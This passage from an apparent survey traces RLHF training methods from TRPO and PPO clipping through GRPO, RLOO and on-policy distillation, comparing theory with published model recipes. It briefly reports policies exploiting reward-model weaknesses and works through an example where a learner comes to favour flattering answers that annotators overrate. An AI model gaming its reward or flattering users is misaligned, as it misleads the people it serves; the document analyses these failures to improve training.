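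### TRPO: a constraint instead of a penalty

Mixing policies is impractical with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the bound to any two policies:

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the surrogate's estimate of the new policy's total reward, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. When the two policies are the same, the right side equals $J(\pi)$, so a learner that maximizes it at every update never gets worse.

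Following this rule literally leads to tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the coefficient is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 396, while no change of policy could raise the surrogate by more than 100. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence, which defines the trust region, and maximizes the surrogate within it. Schulman and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 in their robot experiments. They limited the average divergence instead of the largest, since nobody can check every situation. They also ignored errors in the estimated advantages, which Kakade and Langford had taken into account.

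TRPO taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forward. Only one task was small enough to enforce the limit on policy change in every situation, and doing so gave similar results but somewhat slower learning.

Later papers supplied some of the missing theory. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved an improvement bound based on average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a limit on how much a single TRPO update can reduce reward. This limit is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but it gives TRPO's constraint a justification it lacked in 2015.

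### PPO: clipping instead of a constraint

TRPO needs second-order calculations, which are expensive for large networks, and it doesn't work with some common designs, such as a policy that shares parameters with its value function. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective. Let $\rho$ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

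$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. The usual value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has reached 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and PPO uses the smaller. Since 1.2 is a constant, its gradient is zero, so this term neither raises nor lowers the action's probability.

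| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raises the probability | raises the probability | no gradient |
| Negative advantage | no gradient | lowers the probability | lowers the probability |

Updates for other actions can still move this action's probability further, because all actions share the network's parameters. Clipping therefore removes an incentive to leave the trust region but doesn't keep the policy inside it. Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic lower bound, but it bounds the surrogate, whereas TRPO's theorem bounds the true reward. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that this form of PPO loses the idea of guaranteed improvement.

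PPO gave developers a method that takes a few lines of code and makes several passes over each batch. Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the best result on each task.

| Limit on each update | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, adjusted during training | 0.74 |
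| KL penalty, fixed | 0.72 |

Some limit was clearly necessary, though a single task caused the negative score. The KL penalties are closer to the theorem but scored lower than the best clipping setting. They limit the change from one policy to the next, whereas the penalty that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "the trust region of RLHF" keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy.

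### Does clipping explain PPO's success?

Two studies of simulated robots tested whether these methods work for the stated reasons. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the quantities that the theory relies on. It compared gradients from the usual batches of about 2,000 pairs of situations and actions with a near-exact gradient from ten million pairs. The two often pointed in quite different directions. Late in training, their correlation was sometimes zero or negative, even though the robots kept improving.

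The value network's predictions were off by about 50%, but they were still useful, because robots trained without any baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward. The surrogate tracked the true reward early in training, but later the updates that raised it often lowered the true reward. With far more data, the surrogate and the true reward agreed much better for TRPO. PPO's updates still consistently pointed toward lower reward, so noise alone did not explain PPO's mismatch.

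In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the standard PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and choosing the network's initial weights in a particular way. They trained robots with every combination of four of the additions and found that PPO needed the three named above to achieve its best results. Overall, the additions affected the final reward more than the choice between TRPO and PPO did.

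Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether PPO maintains a trust region. At the start of each batch every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can be any size. In their runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed small when the settings were well tuned. They suggest that this depends heavily on how the objective is optimized, including the learning rate and momentum.

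TRPO therefore preserves part of the original rationale, since it measures and limits the divergence. PPO's clipping has a well-documented origin in the theory, but it preserves less of the rationale because it doesn't enforce the limit. Much of PPO's advantage over TRPO also came from sources other than clipping.

### GRPO: a group average instead of a value network

PPO's value network is usually another large language model, which takes up memory and must learn alongside the policy. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes such networks as expensive and noisy. Ilyas and colleagues' result suggests that training needs a baseline, but not necessarily one that predicts the reward accurately.

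Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one step ruins a 1,000-token solution, training discourages the sound steps as much as the faulty one. GRPO also needs several answers per prompt. Repeating a task this way is easy for a language model but often hard for a robot.

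In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO has two biases. The first comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages of right and wrong answers in a group of eight, where a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

| Right answers | GRPO: right, wrong | Without the division: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47, −0.35 | 0.88, −0.13 |
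| 4 of 8 | 0.94, −0.94 | 0.50, −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35, −2.47 | 0.13, −0.88 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so training no longer follows the gradient of average reward. But Lambert notes that a hard problem with a single correct attempt may be especially informative, and removing the division reduces its influence.

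The second bias comes from averaging the loss over each answer's tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, it reinforces the tokens of short ones more strongly. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, and it divides every answer's loss by the same constant rather than by its length.

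### Back to REINFORCE

These corrections bring GRPO close to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that this simpler approach suits RLHF. In a version called RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. RLOO doesn't use a value network, probability ratios or clipping.

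When one answer in a group of eight is right, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1/7. Dr. GRPO gives them 7/8 and −1/8. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages are always $G/(G-1)$ times Dr. GRPO's, where $G$ is the group size, a factor that a change in learning rate would cancel.

The remaining difference is clipping, which matters only when developers take several gradient steps on the same batch. With one step per batch, every ratio is 1 when the program computes the gradient, so clipping does nothing and the learning rate sets the size of the update, as in REINFORCE. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, so some runs labelled PPO or GRPO have no clipped trust region.

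### From small token changes to a large answer change

Reusing a batch requires importance weighting, which corrects for the difference between the policy that wrote the answers and the one in training. If a whole answer counts as a single action, the only situation is the prompt, and the old and new policies see the same prompts. The performance difference lemma then becomes

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,A_\pi(x,y)\right].$$

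This holds for changes of any size, provided the old policy can produce every answer that the new one can. The problem that motivated Kakade and Langford, that a changed policy reaches unfamiliar situations, no longer arises. The difficulty now is that the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, which can be very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, each is well inside PPO's clipping range, but the ratio for the whole answer is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. That answer could outweigh everything else in the batch.

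The problem remains when some ratios are above 1 and others below, as happens in practice. Suppose the ratio at every token varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new policy's coverage coefficient, with the old policy as the reference, is then 1.01 per token and again about 21,000 for the whole answer. In offline learning terms, the batch barely covers the new policy. A trust region on whole answers would keep this coefficient small.

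PPO and GRPO avoid such large numbers by using a separate ratio for each token and ignoring the change in how likely the preceding text is. TRPO's surrogate makes the same approximation. *EPIC* (2026) identifies the exact weight for a token as the product of the ratios up to and including that token, which is about 2.7 at the hundredth token in the example. The paper derives clipping limits for this product from TRPO's theory and reports better reasoning performance than other clipping methods.

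Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from 2025, gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is 1.01 in the example. The default range for this ratio is 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a 1,000-token answer, these limits correspond to a product of token ratios between 0.74 and 1.49, and for a 10,000-token answer, between 0.05 and 55. GSPO's weight applies to the whole answer, as the reward does, but the geometric mean isn't the weight in the equation above.

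### What the clipping range measures

Clipping can also be too strict. PPO measures how much the policy has changed using only the sampled token, which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a noisy estimate of the change across the vocabulary. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ratio is 3, so with a positive advantage PPO stops the gradient, although the probability has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. If another token's probability falls from 90% to 73%, the change is 85 times as large, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81.

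This matters for reasoning because a rare token may begin a useful new step. Magistral's developers raised the upper limit to address this. A method called DPPO is closer to TRPO. It measures the change in the next-token probabilities directly and would allow both changes in the example. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO still uses the same threshold at every position in an answer.

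CISPO, another recent method, caps the weight and keeps the gradient. With a cap of 2, the rare token in the example would still become more likely, but with a weight of 2 instead of 3. This is truncated importance weighting, a standard statistical technique that reduces noise but adds some bias. The cap limits how much one token can influence an update but doesn't stop the policy from moving further away from the old policy.

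| Method | What it checks | Default range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ratio for each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | no gradient for moving further |
| GSPO | geometric mean of the answer's ratios | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | no gradient for moving further |
| CISPO | ratio for each token | 0 to 2 | capped weight |
| DPPO | share of next-token probability that moved | 0 to 0.2 | no gradient for moving further |

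The defaults in the table come from a comparison that Lambert adapts from Marek and Ryabinin. The theorems don't determine these numbers, and *BandPO* (2026) notes that the right choice of clipping limits is still an open question.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers now also use importance weighting to correct a mismatch that wasn't foreseen in the original theory. They generate answers with one program and train on them with another. The two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters, because they use different numerical precision and divide the calculations differently. The training data are then slightly off-policy before the first update. In asynchronous systems, where sampling continues during training, the sampler may also be using older parameters.

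The usual remedy is to multiply each token's loss by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the sampling program, often capped at 2. According to Lambert, the major open-source training libraries all use this correction. It is separate from PPO's ratio, which measures how the policy changes over several steps on the same batch. The correction matters more for long reasoning, because small differences per token add up over thousands of tokens.

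Without a correction for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, training can favour a token that is no better than the alternatives. Suppose two next tokens have the same positive advantage and the trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler picks the first one 60% of the time. Training then reinforces the first token more often, and the policy drifts toward it. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts this average drift and leaves only the part of the update that depends on which token did better. Lambert reports that many leading labs have quietly adopted it.

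Lambert writes that much recent work on reinforcement learning algorithms concerns this mismatch, especially in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GSPO and CISPO both came from organizations training such models, where token ratios are particularly unstable. Their benefits may be smaller in academic experiments with smaller models.

### Why reusing a batch goes wrong

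In *BRAT*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated what a trust region protects against in language model training. They sampled 64 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They computed an update from 16 of the answers and measured how well it matched the ideal direction, which shifts probability from worse answers to better ones. The match was about nine times weaker on the other 48 answers than on those 16. It was still well above chance, so some of the apparent improvement carried over to the other answers, but most of it was specific to the 16.

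Repeated passes over a batch therefore reinforce chance features of the sample as well as useful patterns. Zhou and colleagues propose replacing PPO's sudden cut-off with weights that fall gradually to zero as a token's ratio approaches a limit. With four passes over each batch, their method avoided collapse and had higher average accuracy on most benchmarks, with less variation between runs.

Their result fits what Ilyas and colleagues found with robots, where a typical batch gave a poor estimate of the gradient. It also suggests that the rationale for small updates carries over only in part. TRPO's theorem assumes exact advantages and limits updates to guard against unfamiliar situations. Small updates are still useful here, but mostly against error in the estimates, which seems to be the larger danger. Conservative policy iteration did guard against estimation error, by checking each proposed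 update on fresh samples. Developers could do something similar by holding back some answers to each prompt and ending the passes over a batch once the update stops helping on those answers.

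## How the cases compare, and which ideas reached published recipes

How closely a method follows its theorem is a poor predictor of whether developers use it. PPO's clipping became routine in language model training even though much of its proof did not carry over. Technical reports on recent open models show how far developers adopted the other ideas.

### Six recipes from 2025 and 2026

Six reports give enough detail for a comparison. The three from 2025 are Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 3, Mistral AI's on Magistral, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, on a trillion-parameter model. The three from 2026 are *DeepSeek-V4* and two NVIDIA reports, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

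| Model | Reward ensemble or uncertainty penalty | KL penalty | Fresh answers from the policy | On-policy distillation | Exploration bonus | Clipped or corrected ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | averages reward models' weights | not stated | yes | cites the method | none | not stated |
| Magistral | none | dropped | yes | none | tried, then dropped | raised upper limit |
| Kimi K2 | none | toward the previous policy | yes | none | none | none |
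| Nemotron 3 Ultra | none | toward a frozen copy, on some prompts | yes, some slightly old | over ten teachers | none | clipped, corrected, masked |
| DeepSeek-V4 | none | not stated | yes | over ten teachers | none | through GRPO |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | none | toward a frozen copy, on some prompts | yes, some slightly old | six teachers | none | corrected, masked |

"None" means only that the report describes none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish far less detail about how they train their leading closed models, so they may well use methods that are missing here. Reports on open models can also lack detail. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, read 13 reports on open models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that OpenAI's report on gpt-oss gave no detail about the training methods in question.

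The six reports mostly cite other methods papers, rather than theorems, for their training methods. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* cites Thinking Machines' post on distillation, which in turn names DAgger. Kimi K2 is connected to theory more directly. It keeps the objective of an earlier model, Kimi k1.5, whose developers adapted it from mirror descent, an optimization method with its own guarantees.

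### What the developers kept

Gemma 3 comes closest to using a reward ensemble, but it averages the weights of its reward models into a single model, which leaves no disagreement to penalize. The other developers don't report even weight averaging, although NVIDIA ran into the problem that pessimism is supposed to solve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. NVIDIA responded with a larger judge, built from the Ultra model itself, that reasons about two answers before scoring them. After each round of RLHF, it also looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected data to target them. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the judge scores each answer on several criteria and training uses the mean, which can average out independent errors but adds no pessimism.

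DeepSeek dropped separate scalar reward models. Its policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this makes scoring very robust. But because the judge and the policy share parameters, they could easily share errors too, much as similar reward models in an ensemble do.

The KL penalty is becoming less common as a safeguard. Four of the 13 recipes that Pan read had removed it, and the training library TRL sets its coefficient to zero by default. Both Nemotron recipes bring it back in another form. On prompts that no specialist covers, they use a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. This amounts to the KL penalty without a reward, and it serves the penalty's original purpose from 2016, which was to preserve what a network has already learned.

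On-policy distillation is the clearest success among the ideas that came from theory. DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with it. However, developers now use it mainly to merge specialist models into one, which wasn't DAgger's purpose. Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat distillation as a way to preserve behaviour and transfer it between training stages.

None of the six recipes includes an exploration bonus, even though reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward can't reinforce a solution that the model never writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Giving partial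 credit for similar text made even very improbable targets learnable, provided the partial credit steered the model towards the target.

NVIDIA's developers dealt with the problem by fine-tuning their models, before reinforcement learning, on reasoning generated by other models, including DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3. This makes good answers more likely without any search for them. It helps less when a developer's model is already the strongest available, which is when exploration bonuses would seem most useful.

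### The eight cases side by side

The next table sets out the eight translations. Where the verdict is "supplied afterwards", the entry also says how well the explanation fits.

| Principle | Its job in the proof | Practical stand-in | Verdict | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism about rewards | subtract a margin that covers the error | disagreement among reward models | partly preserved | theory to practice, through earlier offline methods |
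| Pessimism about policies | charge for poor coverage | KL penalty | supplied afterwards; the penalty grows too slowly | practice first |
| Pessimism through an adversary | do well under every plausible reward | supervised loss added to DPO | supplied afterwards; the proof needs convexity | practice first |
| Pessimism in selection | limit what reward errors can gain | rejection sampling with a score threshold | preserved | theory to method |
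| On-policy data | correct errors where the policy now goes | fresh answers with fresh judgements | supplied afterwards; a good fit | practice first |
| Interactive imitation | correct the learner in situations it reaches | teacher's probabilities on the student's answers | partly preserved | theory to practice |
| Optimism | test options that may be better than they look | an extra term in DPO, or counts of final answers | preserved for the extra term in XPO, lost for the counts | theory to method |
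| Small policy changes | keep the estimated gain close to the true one | clipped probability ratios | partly preserved | theory to practice |

Some rows cover several methods with different verdicts. The rationale for pessimism still applies in part to ensembles, but no longer to weight averaging. χPO restored the property that the KL penalty lacked. The case for on-policy data applies only in part when the answers are fresh but the judgements are old.

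The two methods that follow their proofs most closely, InferenceTimePessimism and XPO, appear in none of the six recipes. Clipping and distillation appear in several, though their proofs are weaker. Theorists designed InferenceTimePessimism and XPO to satisfy a theorem, which explains the close match, and both are much newer than clipping, so the pattern doesn't mean that sound proofs discourage developers from using a method.

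### Can developers measure what the proof requires?

A method tends to keep its rationale when developers can sample or query the quantity in its proof. InferenceTimePessimism estimates its threshold from a batch of scored answers, and in distillation the teacher model can supply a probability for any token the student writes. But a confidence set contains every reward function that fits the data reasonably well, and nobody can list all of those functions for a neural network. Developers instead used convenient measures of spread, such as disagreement between models trained with different random seeds or the shape of the top scores, and lost some or all of the rationale.

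Distillation also provides a counterexample, because a teacher answers every query but its answers may not help the student much. After two rounds of distillation, Nemotron 3 Ultra had closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on a software engineering benchmark, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes the difference to reasoning that the teacher had learned from another model's solutions and that the student rarely produced. Briefly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's data before distillation raised its final score on a web-browsing benchmark from 33.0 to 44.4, but added only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

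Following the mathematics more closely doesn't always help. DeepSeek computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. This required considerable engineering, including a system that loads the teachers on demand and rebuilds their probabilities from stored network states. In NVIDIA's preliminary tests, however, matching more of the teacher's distribution brought no improvement and worsened results on some agent tasks, perhaps because the teacher's probabilities are unreliable on text it would never have written.

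For its second stage of distillation, Nemotron 3.5 Super replaces the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% current student. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the token's score would normally be $\log(0.001/0.5)$, or −6.2. With the mixture it is −0.22, which is about the lowest score any token can get. The developers use the mixture to stabilize training, but it also limits the damage from a large teacher error on a single token.

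Interruptions can bias fresh samples toward short answers. In DeepSeek's system, other jobs can interrupt a model partway through an answer. If each 1,000 tokens carried a 10% chance of interruption and the system restarted interrupted answers from scratch, a 1,000-token answer would finish on a given attempt 90% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 35% of the time. The shorter answers would be overrepresented in the training data by a factor of about 2.6, so the data would no longer be on-policy. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and resuming where the model stopped. How much freshness matters for distillation is in dispute. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that a stored set of the student's answers often works better than fresh ones.

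The pattern for convenient spreads also has exceptions, because a convenient spread can be partly useful if it grows for the same reason as the error. Coste and colleagues' ensembles caught errors caused by random label noise, because that noise also made the reward models disagree. DEPO computes its margins from the features of a frozen model, which are hardly ideal, but it still broadened the comparisons it collected.

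### Theory as explanation and repair

In three of the eight cases, developers used the method before theorists explained it. Something similar is happening again with on-policy distillation. DAgger inspired the method, but *An RL View of OPD* (2026) analyses it as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. By the time that paper appeared, the method had already spread, often in code that reused PPO's updates and clipping.

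Late theory can still correct a practice. One example concerns the gradient of the KL penalty, which many programs computed wrongly. GRPO's usual estimate of the divergence, for an answer sampled from the policy, is

$$k \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

Averaged over the policy's answers, $k$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended. But training uses the gradient of $k$, and a program that treats the sampled answers as fixed gets

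$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla\log\pi] \;=\; \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

because the second expectation is always zero. The program reports one divergence and penalizes the reverse one, which barely registers how rare an answer is under the reference policy. As pessimism, the penalty in these programs was even weaker than the one in the theory.

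Weighting $k$ by the ratio of the current policy to the one that produced the sample fixes the gradient. DeepSeek-V3.2 used such a correction, and TRL now applies it whenever the penalty is on. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL library was slower to adopt one. Pan reports that a NeMo-RL developer added a correction by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos as an option in June 2025, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a bug fix made the correction standard for every run with a KL penalty. A correct gradient may matter little when the penalty is small, which would explain why developers tolerated the error for so long.

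This pattern also has clear counterexamples. The theorems behind trust regions came 15 years before PPO, and DAgger came 13 years before Agarwal and colleagues applied its idea to language models. In both cases, the theorem came into wide use only after researchers developed a practical method.

### Why some methods spread

Developers may adopt a method for reasons unrelated to its rationale. Pan tracked whether 1,598 general reinforcement learning methods for language models, from papers dated January 2025 to June 2026, appeared in the code of seven open-source training libraries. Only 37 appeared in any of them. The table compares the 2025 papers whose methods reached a library with a sample of the 2025 papers whose methods didn't.

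| Share of papers | In a library | Not in a library |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a policy of at least 30 billion parameters | 41% | 10% |
| Only changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the loss | 29% | 9% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |

Ease of implementation therefore seems to help ideas get adopted, as it probably did for distillation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because χPO and XPO are also tiny changes to DPO, and DeepSeek went to great trouble to run distillation over the full vocabulary.

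Developers made some of these choices to save compute. Weight averaging avoids running several reward models, GRPO avoids a value network, and distillation uses far less GPU time than reinforcement learning once the teachers exist. But training more than ten specialist teachers takes a lot of compute, as does using a judge the size of the policy. Developers evidently accept the extra compute when they expect a method to improve the model.

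The move to checkable rewards removed much of the need for pessimism in mathematics and code. This is unlikely to be the main reason for its absence, because the six reports also describe no pessimism in the chat stages, where learned judges still score the answers and NVIDIA's policies still exploited them. Better judges are a more plausible explanation for those stages. But the reports don't compare a larger judge with a smaller, pessimistic one with the same compute, so it is unclear which is the better use of it.

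The most likely obstacle to adopting χPO and XPO is that both modify DPO, while the six recipes rely on reinforcement learning and distillation. Scale may be another obstacle, since the original tests of both methods used models with at most 8 billion parameters. However, Pan's figures show only associations, and large experiments tend to come from well-known companies whose work attracts attention anyway.

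Pan found no discussion that cited the paper for 96% of the 1,561 methods that didn't reach a library, and maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12. Users also complain about different problems from the ones researchers work on. In 48 public reports of training failures, 12 users blamed the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and none blamed a loss of variety, which 156 of the methods address. But 23 of the reports gave no cause, so a loss of variety could have caused some of those failures.

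Thirteen methods published since 2025 are now in three or more libraries. Most adjust clipping, probability ratios or the way the loss averages over tokens, and none estimates uncertainty about the reward. The 13 large-model reports mention using only eight of these thirteen methods.

### When an accurate reward model is a poor teacher

Most of the theorems behind the eight cases come from general reinforcement learning, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from RLHF in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They wanted to explain why more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies. Their explanation is reward variance, or how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers the current policy tends to give.

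Suppose a prompt has three answers and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True reward | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The first model ranks all three answers correctly, while the second wrongly puts C above B. If the policy gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C, the scores have a variance of 0.000025 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. The gradient that raises A's probability is proportional to the gap between A's score and the average score. That gap is 0.005 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, so the less accurate model produces a gradient 100 times as large.

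Now suppose the policy outputs A and C half the time each. The first reward model pushes the policy toward A three times as strongly as the second does, so it is better for training this policy. A benchmark would miss this difference if it measured only accuracy or ignored which policy the reward model will train.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance shrinks both the gradient and its rate of change, so training can't quickly escape the flat region. They also prove that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost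 every ranking wrong.

The time limit applies to any language model that chooses tokens in the usual way, but the comparisons between reward models assume a separate parameter for every answer. Both results also assume exact gradients and very small steps. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the main predictions. In some of them, training on a proxy reward worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy separated the policy's answers more clearly.

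GRPO partly compensates for low variance by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, it would treat the two reward models alike as long as the policy gave only A and B. But the division also magnifies noise when the scores are nearly equal, and it can't help when every attempt gets the same score. Six of the seven libraries in Pan's study include dynamic sampling, which skips prompts where the model's attempts are all correct or all wrong. Dynamic sampling comes from a training system called DAPO, whose developers wanted to avoid updates on prompts with no signal.

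Averaging the reward models in an ensemble can also lower reward variance, which can slow training even as the averaging removes errors. The variance of the mean reward is never higher than the average variance of the individual models, and it is lower whenever the models differ in how far apart they score the policy's answers. The theorems on pessimism don't cover this slowdown, because they assume that training finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, regardless of how long that takes.

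## What the record implies for choosing alignment theory research

Funders and researchers have to decide how much effort to put into alignment theory, and into which kinds. The history of these eight ideas looks like useful evidence, but people could use it to argue in either direction. A sceptic could say that developers often kept a method after its proof stopped applying, or had it before the proof existed, so the money should go to experiments. An optimist could reply that clipping and on-policy distillation both grew out of theorems and are now in wide use. Both arguments need the same three premises:

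1. The eight cases are typical of what happens when researchers apply theory to alignment.
2. Methods that raised scores, or that developers adopted, made models better aligned.
3. Other kinds of alignment theory will fare about as well as the statistical theory of reinforcement learning.

### Ideas that left no trace

All eight ideas led to at least one published method for language models. A theorem that never led to a method wouldn't be among them, and researchers seldom write papers about ideas they gave up on, though Gleave and Irving's negative results on ensembles are an exception. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 200 theorems once seemed relevant to RLHF, 20 of them led to a method that somebody tested, and the rationale survived at least partly in 10. Someone who looked only at the tested methods would put the success rate at 50%, but the rate among all the theorems would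 be 5%.

Some successes are missing from the record too. If a theorem persuades a developer not to try something, that decision won't appear in any training recipe. A funder also needs to know what would have happened without the theorem, which the record rarely shows. For example, developers might well have found by trial and error that large policy updates are dangerous. So although the cases are good evidence about how a rationale gets lost, they are poor evidence about how often theory is useful.

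### Better scores and better alignment

Most of the experiments measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers or how many problems the model solved. A judge can prefer an answer because of its length, and accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of honesty. A method's adoption is even weaker evidence that it improves alignment, since developers chose some methods largely to save compute.

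Reinforcement learning may not be the training stage that matters most for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team had expected otherwise, and it warns that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. If the result does generalise, a complete theory of the reinforcement learning stage would explain only a small part of why current models behave safely, though it could still explain how later training damages that behaviour.

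### When the feedback is wrong on average

The main limit of these theorems is that they deal with errors caused by too little data. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned reward, and $\bar r$ the reward that training would arrive at with unlimited labels from the same source. Then

$$\hat r - r^* \;=\; (\hat r - \bar r) \;+\; (\bar r - r^*).$$

Error from limited data shrinks as labels accumulate, and the margins in the proofs allow for it. Systematic error in the labels stays the same however many there are, and the theorems usually assume it is zero.

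Suppose an honest answer has a true reward of 1, and annotators rate it correctly on average. A flattering answer has a true reward of 0.9, but annotators overrate it by 0.3. A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of $3/\sqrt N$ from each answer's average rating, where $N$ is the number of ratings for that answer. The learner already has 10,000 ratings of the honest answer.

| Ratings of the flattering answer | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
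|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.17 |

The learner switches to flattery at about 170 ratings. Pessimism protects it only while data are scarce, so collecting more data, which is normally the remedy, removes the protection. An optimistic learner would switch sooner. Hahm and colleagues' reward models, which all learned to favour an irrelevant word, had the same kind of problem.

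Some guarantees account for systematic error. In Huang and colleagues' bounds, $\varepsilon$ includes any difference from the true reward, whatever its cause, and SquareχPO allows for corrupted labels. But these guarantees are very weak when that error is large.

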